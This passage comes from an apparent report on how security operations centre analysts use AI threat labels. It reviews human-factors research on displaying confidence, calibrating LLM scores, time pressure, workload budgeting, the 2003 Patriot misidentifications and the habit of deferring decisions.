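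One group knew the detector's overall accuracy. Another knew its predictive values, which are the share of "danger" alerts that were real and the share of silent trials that were safe. A third knew its hit rate and correct rejection rate, which is the share of harmless trials on which it stayed silent. The table shows the results for the less accurate of the two detectors. "Relied on silence" means that a student neither checked the photographs nor reported a threat when the detector was silent.

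| What students knew | Figures displayed | Relied on silence | Correct threat decisions | Total score, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 84% | 10.6 |
| Predictive values | 54% and 92% | 84% | 86% | 11.0 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% | 85% | 9.9 |

Across both detectors, students who knew the hit and correct rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than the other two groups. The groups found threats about equally well, so the difference came mainly from the joystick task, which students neglected while they checked photographs unnecessarily. A display that helps people decide what to check may therefore save time without improving the labels.

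Du and colleagues' standard for ideal reliance on silence is doubtful. They set it at 92% because the detector was right on 92% of silent trials, but all silent trials looked the same until students opened the photographs, so students couldn't check only the 8% that contained a threat. If a check lost more than it gained, they should never have checked, and otherwise they should always have checked. A check could gain at most about 0.4 points on average, so relying on silence almost every time was probably right in this game. In an SOC with the earlier ten-to-one costs, the same 8% would justify a check by analyst A.

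Hit rates are hard to use because people must combine them with how common attacks are. A detector that catches 99% of attacks can still raise mostly false alarms, as in the earlier base-rate example. A security product's test report may give a hit rate, but an analyst looking at an alert needs to know what share of such alerts in their organisation turn out to be attacks.

Soldiers face the same problem with devices that identify friendly troops. In a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, summarised by Du and colleagues, the device was always right when it identified somebody as friendly, but "unknown" could mean a friendly, hostile or neutral person. Participants who knew how often "unknown" meant a real target adjusted their trust and reliance better than those who did not. An address missing from a company's list of approved VPNs is similarly "unknown". Analysts need to know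 how many such addresses have turned out to belong to intruders, because they can learn little from the label alone.

A predictive value is an average across all verdicts of the same kind. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts knew how reliable "not malicious" verdicts were on average, but nearly half missed the attack that had been given that label. They would have needed a reliability figure for that specific email to see that its verdict was doubtful.

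In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

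This is some of the strongest evidence for displaying confidence, because the participants were experienced professionals doing a realistic task. It also suggests a remedy for the harm that wrong advice caused in Sarter and Schroeder's earlier icing experiment. But analysts rarely get the quick feedback that pilots do, so a changing confidence figure may be less useful in triage.

### Words, colours and graded alarms

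The same uncertainty can look very different depending on how the screen shows it. In Alert 2 from the discussion of prediction sets, for example, "VPN use" (41%) was only slightly ahead of "stolen credentials" (33%).

| Display | What the analyst sees | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | "VPN use" | Whether the model nearly chose another label |
| Percentage | "VPN use, 41%" | Which labels share the other 59% |
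| Words | "VPN use, low confidence" | What range "low" covers |
| Colour band | "VPN use" on a yellow bar | Whether yellow refers to confidence or danger |
| Graded alarm | "Warning: possible attack" | Which explanation is most likely |

Words are easy to read but imprecise. Fregosi and colleagues chose them because people interpret percentages differently, and point out that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. But using words still leaves the designer to decide whether 75% counts as "high". In an SOC, the boundaries could instead be based on the response, so that a "low" chance of an attack means closing the alert, "medium" means checking it and "high" means escalating it.

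Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested coloured bars that also contained a percentage. In their 2009 experiment, 41 students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether a target was present. A yellow bar meant a 25% chance of a target, an orange one 50% and a red one 75%, and these figures matched the true frequencies. When a poor image contained no target, students wrongly reported one 41% of the time with a yellow bar, 81% with a red bar and 57% with no bar.

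Spain and Bliss compare this increase to automation bias, but their averages suggest a different interpretation once the number of empty images is considered.

| Poor images, 24 with each bar | Yellow bar, 25% | Red bar, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Empty images | 18 | 6 |
| False alarms per student | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Correct decisions by students | about 53% | about 64% |
| Correct decisions if students had followed the bar | 75% | 75% |

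Following the bar here means reporting a target whenever it was red and never when it was yellow. Students made fewer false alarms with the red bar than with the yellow because few of the red-bar images had no target. The averages imply that students could hardly tell targets from other objects on the poor images. They would have done better by following the bars more closely. A higher false-alarm rate at high confidence is therefore not enough to show automation bias, since an accurate warning should make people more willing to report a target.

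The aid's reputation also affected the students' answers. Half of them read that the aid was highly advanced and half that it was obsolete, although its advice was equally accurate in both cases. On poor images with a red bar, students told it was advanced reported a target on 20.3 of 24 images, compared with 17.8 for those told it was obsolete. SOC analysts might similarly give more weight to a percentage from a product with impressive marketing.

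Confidence is most useful when it is shown where people are already looking. In a follow-up to the combat-identification experiment, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) displayed the device's reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh of coloured cells, either together with the identification or separately. According to Du and colleagues, people relied on the device more appropriately, and told targets apart better, when reliability was shown with the identification rather than separately, and when it was shown as a mesh rather than a pie chart. This favours putting an alert's confidence percentage beside its label instead of in a separate panel.

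Fletcher and three colleagues (2017) drew rings around simulated sonar signals to show how likely each was to be a target. Du and colleagues report that the rings did not improve people's ability to distinguish targets from noise. A probability can still help people choose a better cut-off for calling something a target, even when it adds no new information about an individual signal.

Graded alarms build the cut-offs into the display. A two-state system either stays silent or raises an alarm, while a three-state system also gives warnings when it is less certain. Wiczorek and Manzey explain in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that if most of a two-state system's alarms are false, people either ignore them, which is unsafe, or check every one, which takes time from other work. Grading lets people respond differently to warnings and more certain alarms. Wiczorek,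 Manzey and Zirk describe earlier evidence in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that three-state systems can reduce these problems.

To illustrate the possible gain in an SOC, suppose 100 alerts include 20 attacks. Grading divides the alerts into 30 alarms, of which 15 are attacks, and 70 warnings, of which 5 are attacks.

| Display | Response | Expected cost |
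|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | Analyst A checks all 100 | 68 |
| Alarms and warnings | SOC escalates 30 alarms, A checks 70 warnings | 45.5 |

The saving comes from escalating the alarms without a quick check, because analyst A would have missed some of the attacks among them. If A checked the alarms and closed the warnings, the cost would be 87.5, which is higher than without grading. Each grade therefore needs clear instructions, or analysts may treat "warning" as permission to ignore the alert. The calculation assumes that A's error rates stay the same for warnings, though warnings are probably harder to judge.

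Du and colleagues found, both in their own work and in Wiczorek and Manzey's, that graded alarms mainly helped people divide their attention. People therefore did better on their other task, but not at detection. Tier 1 analysts have plenty of other tasks, so grading may help them there, but an SOC should not expect grading alone to make them better at recognising an intruder.

### Confident wording in a simulated SOC

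A tool can convey confidence without using a figure or colour. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. The participants were familiar with technical systems, but not all were professional analysts. Like many real products, the tool conveyed confidence through wording and visual emphasis rather than explicit probabilities.

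Malamas and Koutras report that people accepted assertively worded recommendations more often than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone when explaining their decisions. People also moved towards automatic acceptance sooner when most recommendations sounded confident. Those who met misleading advice early kept overruling the tool even after it had become more accurate.

These findings are plausible, but the published data can't establish them. The paper does not give the number of participants, the size of any effect or a statistical test. Malamas and Koutras also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour. If so, it is unclear how some people could have met errors earlier than others, or seen confident recommendations more often. If the frequency of confident recommendations varied only within the session, its effect is hard to separate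 from growing familiarity or from changes in the alerts.

An SOC could easily test the wording by randomly assigning analysts to see either "This is VPN use" or "This may be VPN use" on the same past alerts, including some where the label is wrong. If the assertive version increased acceptance of right and wrong labels equally, it would have made analysts more compliant but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

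### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Wording matters more now that LLMs write many of the verdicts. A conventional classifier calculates a score for every label, but an LLM produces text, so developers have to get a confidence figure some other way.

An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it must answer with a one-token code for each label, the probabilities of the codes can serve as confidence scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that, on multiple-choice questions, such scores closely matched accuracy before the model was trained to follow instructions and human preferences. After that training, the expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Token probabilities are also misleading if the model reasons in writing before it answers.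 Once it has written that a login came through a VPN, the code for "VPN use" may get almost 100%, however weak the reasoning was.

Another method is to run the model on the same alert several times and count the answers. If eight of ten runs return "stolen credentials", the confidence score is 80%. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) grouped answers by meaning, so that "stolen password" and "compromised credentials" could count as the same answer. The spread of answers across these groups predicted errors better than a measure that treated each wording as a separate answer.

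Repeated runs measure how consistent a model's answers are, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Similarly, Tsegai and colleagues' five agent designs, all running on one LLM, missed some of the same attacks. Repeated runs also multiply the computation needed for every alert.

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) did this with very difficult academic questions. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, each answered fewer than 10% correctly but usually claimed to be confident, so their calibration errors were above 70 percentage points. The test makes stated confidence look especially bad because the researchers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Current models are also much more capable, so these numbers don't indicate how accurately a 2026 model would state its confidence on security alerts.

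Common tests of language models may encourage overconfidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. An SOC that judges an LLM only by its share of correct verdicts rewards guessing in the same way.

Platt scaling or isotonic regression can correct the scores from all three methods, as long as the SOC has enough past alerts with reliable labels. The SOC would need to repeat the correction whenever the provider changes the model. The correction helps least when an LLM gives a score of 95% on nearly every alert. If only 80% of those labels are right, the SOC can change the display to 80%, but analysts still won't know which labels are wrong.

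## Setting the time allowed for each decision

If the display doesn't show analysts which labels are wrong, they have to work it out from the evidence, which takes time. Psychologists explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with evidence-accumulation models, like the one Mahoney and Houpt fitted to their inspection task. In these models, a person collects evidence until it reaches a threshold, or boundary. Lowering the threshold gives faster answers but more errors, because a few misleading clues are then enough to reach it.

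*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes several evidence accumulation models. In some, each answer has its own running total of evidence, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the answer chosen, so the model can cover any number of labels. The best-known model, the diffusion decision model, covers only two answers and treats evidence for one as evidence against the other.

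### A suggested label as a head start

A simplified two-answer example shows how this works. Suppose an analyst is deciding between "attack" and "harmless" and reads one clue at a time. Each clue independently points to the right answer 70% of the time, and the analyst stops when one answer leads by k clues. The chance of a correct decision is

1 / (1 + (0.3 / 0.7)^k)

A suggested label can act as a head start, as if one clue had already pointed to the suggested answer.

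| Lead required | Clues read, no suggestion | Errors, no suggestion | Errors, right suggestion | Errors, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clues | 3.4 | 16% | 5% | 41% |
| 3 clues | 6.4 | 7% | 3% | 18% |
| 4 clues | 9.3 | 3% | 1% | 8% |

If 87% of the suggested labels are right, as in Microsoft's tests, they reduce total errors at all three thresholds. But deciding faster, by lowering the required lead from four clues to two, adds about 3 percentage points of error when the label is right and 33 when it is wrong.

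An analyst can give the model's label a head start without being biased. A label that is right 87% of the time provides slightly more evidence than two of these clues, so an analyst who requires a lead of only two clues could reasonably accept it without reading anything, but would then catch none of the model's errors.

More time reduces bias from a suggested label if the suggestion affects only where people start. *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination* reports that, when one option has a moderate head start, the diffusion model predicts almost no bias in decisions slower than the median, and that bias faded at nearly the same rate in experiments. The bias can persist if the suggestion changes how people interpret each clue. An analyst who sees "VPN use" and then reads every unclear field as a sign of a VPN may not overcome the bias by reading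 more fields.

People may also set a higher threshold when they believe the advice comes from a machine. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 people online accepted or rejected advice about bone fractures in X-rays. The advice was right about 65% of the time and supposedly came from an algorithm or from other participants. People took 90 milliseconds longer to judge the algorithm's advice, and a higher threshold accounted for this delay in the fitted model. They agreed with both sources about equally often, so the extra caution made no clear difference to their decisions. The threshold was again higher for algorithmic advice in a second experiment, where the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists.

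Faster decisions can also come with a shift in the cut-off, which an SOC would miss if it compared only speed and accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received recommendations took 28.9 seconds on average, compared with 48.5 seconds for people using a "hypothesis-driven" AI. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly. But the recommendations lowered c by 0.19 compared with a control group, which means people gave a positive answer more readily.

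### Choosing a label and checking it

The Hick-Hyman law describes how the number of options affects the time people take to respond. William Hick and Ray Hyman published the experiments behind it in 1952 and 1953. In Hick's version, for n equally likely signals that each have their own response,

reaction time = a + b × log₂(n + 1)

*a* is the time taken to perceive the signal and make the response, and *b* is the time added whenever *n* + 1 doubles. The 1 represents the possibility that no signal appears. On an alert screen, it could represent the option to reject every label.

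The law applies to practised choices among known signals, such as pressing the key that belongs to a light. Checking a threat label means looking something up, and each further label can add nearly the same amount of time:

checking time = reading time + time per label × n

The table assumes that a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15, that reading the alert takes 5 seconds, and that checking a label against the logs takes 15. In the last column, the analyst stops at the right label, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the list.

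| Labels shown | Practised choice | Checking every label | Stopping at the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| 3 | 0.50 s | 50 s | 35 s |
| 8 | 0.68 s | 125 s | 73 s |

Increasing the number of labels from one to eight adds a third of a second to the practised choice and 105 seconds to the full check. The law might predict how long an analyst takes to click a label after deciding on it, but it is little help in predicting how long the decision takes. A designer who relied on it would conclude that long lists add almost no time.

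The straight-line formula is also only approximate, because one look at the VPN field can rule out several labels and a good ranking puts the right label near the top. Stopping at the first label that seems to fit saves time, but that label may be wrong. In Cresswell and colleagues' untimed trial, prediction sets made people significantly faster in only one of three tasks, so a shorter list doesn't guarantee a quicker decision.

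### Five or ten seconds to search a bag

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) directly tested time limits with an imperfect aid. They analysed data from 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a weapon. Participants had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag and moved a small window over the image with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much they searched. For half the session, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a threat.

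Accuracy was 90.4% when people had 10 seconds for each decision and 83.7% when they had 5. Most of the loss came from missed weapons, with accuracy falling by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 on bags without one. Sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96, and people also became more reluctant to report a threat. When no weapon was present, people with less time searched faster but stopped after uncovering less of the bag.

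The scoring probably increased the number of misses, because a bag counted as containing no weapon if time ran out. Some misses may therefore have been unfinished searches. An SOC that closes an alert when a timer expires would make the same kind of error, which it could avoid by leaving the alert open or escalating it.

Under time pressure, people also relied more on their expectations. In each half of the session, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, people were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in the usual place, but with 10 seconds the location made no difference. A hurried analyst might similarly check only the field where signs of the last few attacks appeared.

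The aid did not make up for the shorter time limit. Across both time limits, people were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it, and they did not rely on it more when they had only 5 seconds. Most of the aid's errors were false alarms, and it missed only about 3% of the weapons. Judging from the group averages, people with 5 seconds missed about 15%, so they might have done better to rely more on its "no threat" answers. Rieger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did follow automation more under time pressure, and suggest that those experiments had much stricter time limits.

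### Less time to look at a face

In a later experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found that people relied slightly more on automation under time pressure. The 129 participants, recruited online in the United States, judged whether 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and participants then had unlimited time to answer. After their first answer, they saw the verdict of simulated face-recognition software and could change their minds. They knew that the software was right 92.3% of the time.

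| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The software helped most when people had seen the faces for only 2 seconds, but the time limit made only a small difference. The gain was 0.24 standard deviations larger at 2 seconds than at 10. The interaction between viewing time and advice accounted for about 3% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects (partial eta squared = 0.03), compared with about 64% for the advice itself. An earlier version by Hua and colleagues, with easier faces, showed a similar pattern that was not statistically significant.

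The "reliance" in the paper's title mostly reflects harder judgements. People who saw the faces briefly made more mistakes at first, so they disagreed with the software more often and had more chances to switch to its answer. The averages suggest that they switched in about half of these disagreements at both 2 and 10 seconds.

The experiment can't establish whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice. After a wrong verdict, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial value at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 and 31% at 10. The difference between time limits was not significant (partial eta squared 0.01), but the software made only two errors at each limit. The faces also disappeared before the verdict arrived, so people could not look again, whereas an analyst who disagrees with a label can usually reopen the logs.

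A time limit sometimes speeds up decisions with little loss of accuracy. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports an experiment in which people without AI took 41 seconds with a timer and 63 without one, with accuracy of 59% and 58%. People given AI advice from the start took 39 seconds with a timer and 48 without one, with accuracy of 72% and 74%. Their over-reliance on the AI was 56% with a timer and 51% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People without a timer apparently spent some of their time on work that did not improve their answers. An SOC can find out whether its analysts do the same by testing several time limits on past alerts with known labels.

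### The Patriot misidentifications of 2003

Air defence crews have acted on wrong automated threat labels under time pressure. The US Army's Patriot missile system uses a computer to classify objects on radar. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery checked for the coded signal that identifies friendly aircraft, found none and fired in self-defence. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification equipment was faulty. It also blamed overly broad classification criteria, poor communications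 and training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

CBS News reported that operators have only seconds to override Patriot when it displays a ballistic missile. According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The habit of firing early may therefore have mattered as much as the time limit.

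US Central Command attributed the first misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's identification equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the second case, it found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, as The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the military's system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. The board also described Patriot as largely automatic. This suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine missiles amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board recommended fixing the identification system and giving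 operators more control.

The base-rate problem applies here too. US Patriot units made two mistaken engagements in 41,000 friendly flights, or about one in 20,000, but those two were 18% of the units' 11 engagements.

The diagnosis of automation bias comes from later analysis. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on a review of the crews' performance that a general requested after the shootings. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) argues that operators trusted the system too much because designers, trainers and commanders had prepared them to do so. That is plausible, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check the label by looking for a friendly signal. The missing signal was already one of the computer's reasons for classifying the aircraft as a missile, so checking for it again added little independent evidence. An analyst who confirms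 "VPN use" by looking at the VPN field that the model used makes a similar mistake.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different explanation for the second shooting. After the first, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch, which Hawley considers hindsight bias. If his account is right, extra time to judge the label would not have been enough, because the officer misunderstood what the order would do. An SOC should make sure analysts know whether confirming a label also suspends the account.

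Two accidents can't show how much a longer deadline reduces errors. Waiting could also have been fatal if the Tornado had been a missile. An SOC analyst rarely faces that risk, but an intruder can use the delay to copy data or reach other systems.

### Working out a time budget

An SOC's average checking time has to fit its workload:

seconds per alert = analysts × 3,600 × share of time in use / alerts per hour

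Three analysts who together receive 90 alerts an hour and spend 80% of their time checking them have 96 seconds per alert. If reading an alert takes 5 seconds and checking each label takes 15, as assumed earlier, they can check at most six labels per alert. The number of analysts should exclude anyone on a break or busy with other work.

Planning for 100% would allow 120 seconds, but alerts arrive unevenly. A team that is always busy has no spare time to clear the backlog after a burst. For one analyst, the average wait before a check is approximately

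wait = checking time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time in use. The wait equals one checking time at 50%, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. The table applies the equivalent formula for several workers, known as Erlang C, to the team of three. It assumes that alerts arrive at random, that any free analyst takes the next one and that checking times vary widely around an average of 96 seconds.

| Alerts per hour | Share of time in use | Average wait before a check |
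|---|---|---|
| 68 | 60% | 0.5 minutes |
| 90 | 80% | 1.7 minutes |
| 101 | 90% | 4.2 minutes |
| 108 | 96% | 12 minutes |
| 111 | 99% | 39 minutes |

A 20% increase, from 90 alerts an hour to 108, makes the average wait about seven times as long. At 113 an hour, the team can't keep up, and the queue grows for as long as that rate lasts.

At 108 alerts an hour, adding a fourth analyst would reduce the wait to about 40 seconds. Shortening the average check from 96 seconds to 80 would reduce it to about 1.4 minutes, but analysts would have less time to notice wrong labels. The SOC could also close or escalate more alerts automatically, since fewer are worth checking when the queue is long.

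The SOC should measure checking times on its own alerts, because a time limit based on a different task could be several times too short. Layman and Roden's participants averaged 16 to 21 seconds on impossible-travel alerts, while Bono's analysts took roughly two minutes per email.

### Why one limit doesn't suit every alert

The budget of 96 seconds is an average, and using it as a limit for every alert would cut short the checks that need the most time. Suppose 80% of alerts are clear and need 40 seconds each, while the other 20% are ambiguous and need 320, which averages 96 seconds. If analysts had to stop at 96 seconds on every alert, they would spend less than a third of the time needed on each ambiguous one. The average time per alert would fall to 51 seconds, and the three analysts would be busy only 43% of the time.

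A time limit based on the average response time can be too short. In the baggage experiment, people with a 10-second limit took 4.8 seconds on average to answer correctly, but they took about 3 seconds when they found a weapon and about 6.5 when they correctly cleared a bag. A 5-second limit is longer than the overall average but still cuts off many careful searches.

The evidence-accumulation example gives another reason. An analyst needs about six clues on average to reach 93% accuracy when each clue is right 70% of the time, but about 25 to reach similar accuracy when each is right only 60% of the time. Under a fixed time limit, the analyst has to lower the evidence threshold for ambiguous alerts, which also makes a wrong suggestion more influential.

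An SOC can instead treat the 96 seconds as an average over a shift and let analysts use time saved on clear alerts for ambiguous ones. It can also set a short first limit, after which the analyst either decides or defers. Extra time is worthwhile only if more evidence is available and could change the response.

The number of labels in a prediction set could help determine the time limit for each alert, with less time for one label and more for several. However, a wrong label assigned with high confidence would then get the shortest check. To catch some of these errors, the SOC could give the longer limit to a random sample of single-label alerts.

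## Deciding when two labels look equally likely

Extra time doesn't help analysts who have read all the evidence and still can't choose between two labels. Suppose a model gives another impossible-travel alert a 45% chance of stolen credentials, 40% of VPN use and 15% of a misconfigured tool, and the analyst finds the first two about equally convincing. The analyst may defer the choice by waiting, asking for more evidence or passing the alert on. Whether deferring is sensible depends on why the analyst hesitates.

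| Cause of hesitation | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Nobody has checked whether the Moscow address belongs to an approved VPN | Looking it up |
| Evidence for both labels | The address belongs to an approved VPN, but the user has never used this device before | A response that is acceptable under either label |
| Fear of blame | The analyst favours a password reset, but the account belongs to a director who complained about the last one | A written rule that makes the reset the SOC's decision |

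Analysts may defer because they lack evidence, because the evidence conflicts, or because they fear blame, and the probabilities on the screen could be the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, an SOC can ask analysts who defer to name a fact that would change their response. Those who lack evidence can usually name one. Those with conflicting evidence often can't, because they have already looked for one. Those who fear blame may name facts that would leave the best response unchanged.

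### Shoppers with two good options

Many experiments on putting off a choice come from consumer research. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported that more people chose to wait when they saw two apartments, which differed in price and distance from campus, than when they saw only one. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, ran two similar studies, with 190 and 300 students, who imagined buying products such as laptops and cordless phones. In the second study, everyone looked at the same five products beforehand, so they could not learn anything new about what was on sale from a second option. The table shows averages across the four product categories in each study.

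| Products on offer | Deferred, first study | Deferred, second study |
|---|---|---|
| One attractive product | 41% | 36% |
| Two about equally attractive products | 52% | 47% |
| One attractive and one inferior product | 28% | 18% |

Students were more likely to defer when the second product was also good, and less likely when it was inferior. The number of features on which two good products differed had no significant effect. Dhar concluded that people hesitate when neither option is clearly ahead, however simple or complicated the comparison. In a third study, 30 students thought aloud as they decided. When both products were good, students who deferred voiced, on average, 2.6 favourable thoughts about one and 2.4 about the other, while those who bought one voiced 2.6 about their choice and 1.4 about the alternative.

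Sudeep Bhatia has proposed that a choice is deferred if people have not made it by a certain time (Medical Xpress, 2016). Combined with the evidence-accumulation models used to explain speed and accuracy, this would predict more deferral when two labels look about equally likely, because the evidence takes longer to favour either one.

Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, cast doubt on whether the earlier findings can be reproduced. They re-examined the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 people in total. They compared pairs of options that involved a trade-off with single options, and with pairs in which one option was clearly better. The replications averaged almost 670 people each, which makes them better evidence than the original studies, which had roughly 50 to 75 people in each group.

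Even a solid effect would not transfer directly to triage. A shopper who likes two laptops equally can pick either without making a mistake, but only one explanation of a login is true. A shopper who waits keeps the money, whereas an analyst who waits may leave an intruder in the account. Dhar later found that the closeness of the options influenced deferral less after students had practised putting money values on the differences. The equivalent for analysts is still worth trying in an SOC: they would agree in advance how bad each response would be if it were wrong.

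*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. They did not do this when one option was clearly better. Analysts might therefore hesitate longest over alerts marked "critical", where delay does the most harm.

Tiredness may instead lead people to postpone a decision when waiting would cause no obvious short-term harm. Doctors interviewed for *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* described doing this, but said fatigue mattered little when a patient could die. A stolen password rarely causes visible damage in the first hour, so a tired analyst may leave the alert for later.

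### Whether more options cause indecision

In the best-known demonstration of "choice overload", Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a jam-tasting table in a grocery store. Of the shoppers who saw six jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. A later replication attempt with 504 shoppers in a German supermarket found no such effect.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 63 comparisons of short and long lists of options from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. The short lists averaged seven options and the long ones 34. On average, longer lists had almost no effect on whether people chose or how satisfied they were (0.02 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.12; positive values mean overload). The results varied a good deal between experiments, and people with expertise or clear prior preferences did better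 with more options.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, pooled 99 comparisons with 7,202 people. They found a significant overload effect once they accounted for four conditions that make overload more likely: complex options, a difficult task, uncertain preferences and a wish to minimise effort. Overload can occur under such conditions even if the average effect is near zero, and some of these conditions are familiar in triage.

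Time pressure may also matter. Scheibehenne and colleagues include a small unpublished experiment in which people chose from 6 or 30 chocolates. The longer list lowered satisfaction by 1.21 standard deviations among 21 people under time pressure and by 0.08 among 21 others. That difference could be due to chance, and satisfaction with a chocolate is a poor proxy for choosing the right label. A list of three threat labels is also shorter than most of the "short" lists in this research. The findings could apply to a full catalogue of attack techniques, but they give an SOC no reason to drop a third or fourth label.

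Having to justify a choice seems to matter more. In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?* (2009), Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd tested several possible causes of the effect in three studies with 598 people. Only the need to justify the choice increased it, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. SOC analysts often have to write down why they closed an alert. These notes help later reviewers, but having to write them may also make close decisions harder.

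### Commanders with only bad options

Emergency commanders face a problem closer to the analyst's, because each of their options may cause harm. *Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015), a study of the response to a disaster, describes how people can fail to act when they struggle to choose between outcomes that seem equally bad. *Decision inertia in critical incidents* (2019) defines inertia as continuing to deliberate when no further useful information is available. Commanders go back and forth between assessing the situation, generating options and evaluating them, sometimes until the chance to act has passed.

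For *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison (2017) interviewed 31 British commanders (12 police, 15 fire and 4 ambulance) about difficult decisions in past incidents. Interviews can show what commanders worried about, but not how often inertia occurs or how much harm it does. People may also remember an incident differently once they know how it ended.

Conflicting goals are one reason people struggle to decide. A report from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found that commanders' official goals to "save life" and "reduce harm" conflict, for example when a rescue would endanger the rescuers. An SOC creates a similar conflict if it tells analysts to stop every intruder and never to interrupt the business. Accountability is another reason. *Group processes and interoperability* cites a review in which commanders who had to answer for their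 decisions considered too much information and felt an overwhelming need to protect themselves.

*Avoidant authority* (Shortland, McCusker and colleagues, 2023) concludes that power made soldiers more avoidant, but its experiment with 234 US soldiers gives weaker support for this than the abstract suggests. Each soldier made 16 decisions in eight scenarios, imagining themselves as either a company commander or a higher-ranking battalion commander. In each decision, they chose between an option that advanced the goal and one that avoided causing harm. The assigned rank had no significant effect on which option soldiers chose (p = 0.34). The paper's conclusion depends on how powerful soldiers said they felt, which had a very small relationship with their choices. Because soldiers had to pick one of the two options, the experiment could not measure whether anyone would have failed to decide.

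### Choosing a response without settling the label

An analyst can often act well without knowing which label is right. Suppose the SOC can close the alert, reset the user's password or isolate the user's machine from the network. The harm scores below are invented, on a scale where an unnecessary password reset counts as 1.

| Response | Cost if credentials were stolen | Cost if they were not | Expected cost at a 45% chance of theft |
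|---|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | 50 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Reset the password | 5 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Isolate the machine | 2 | 6 | 4.2 |

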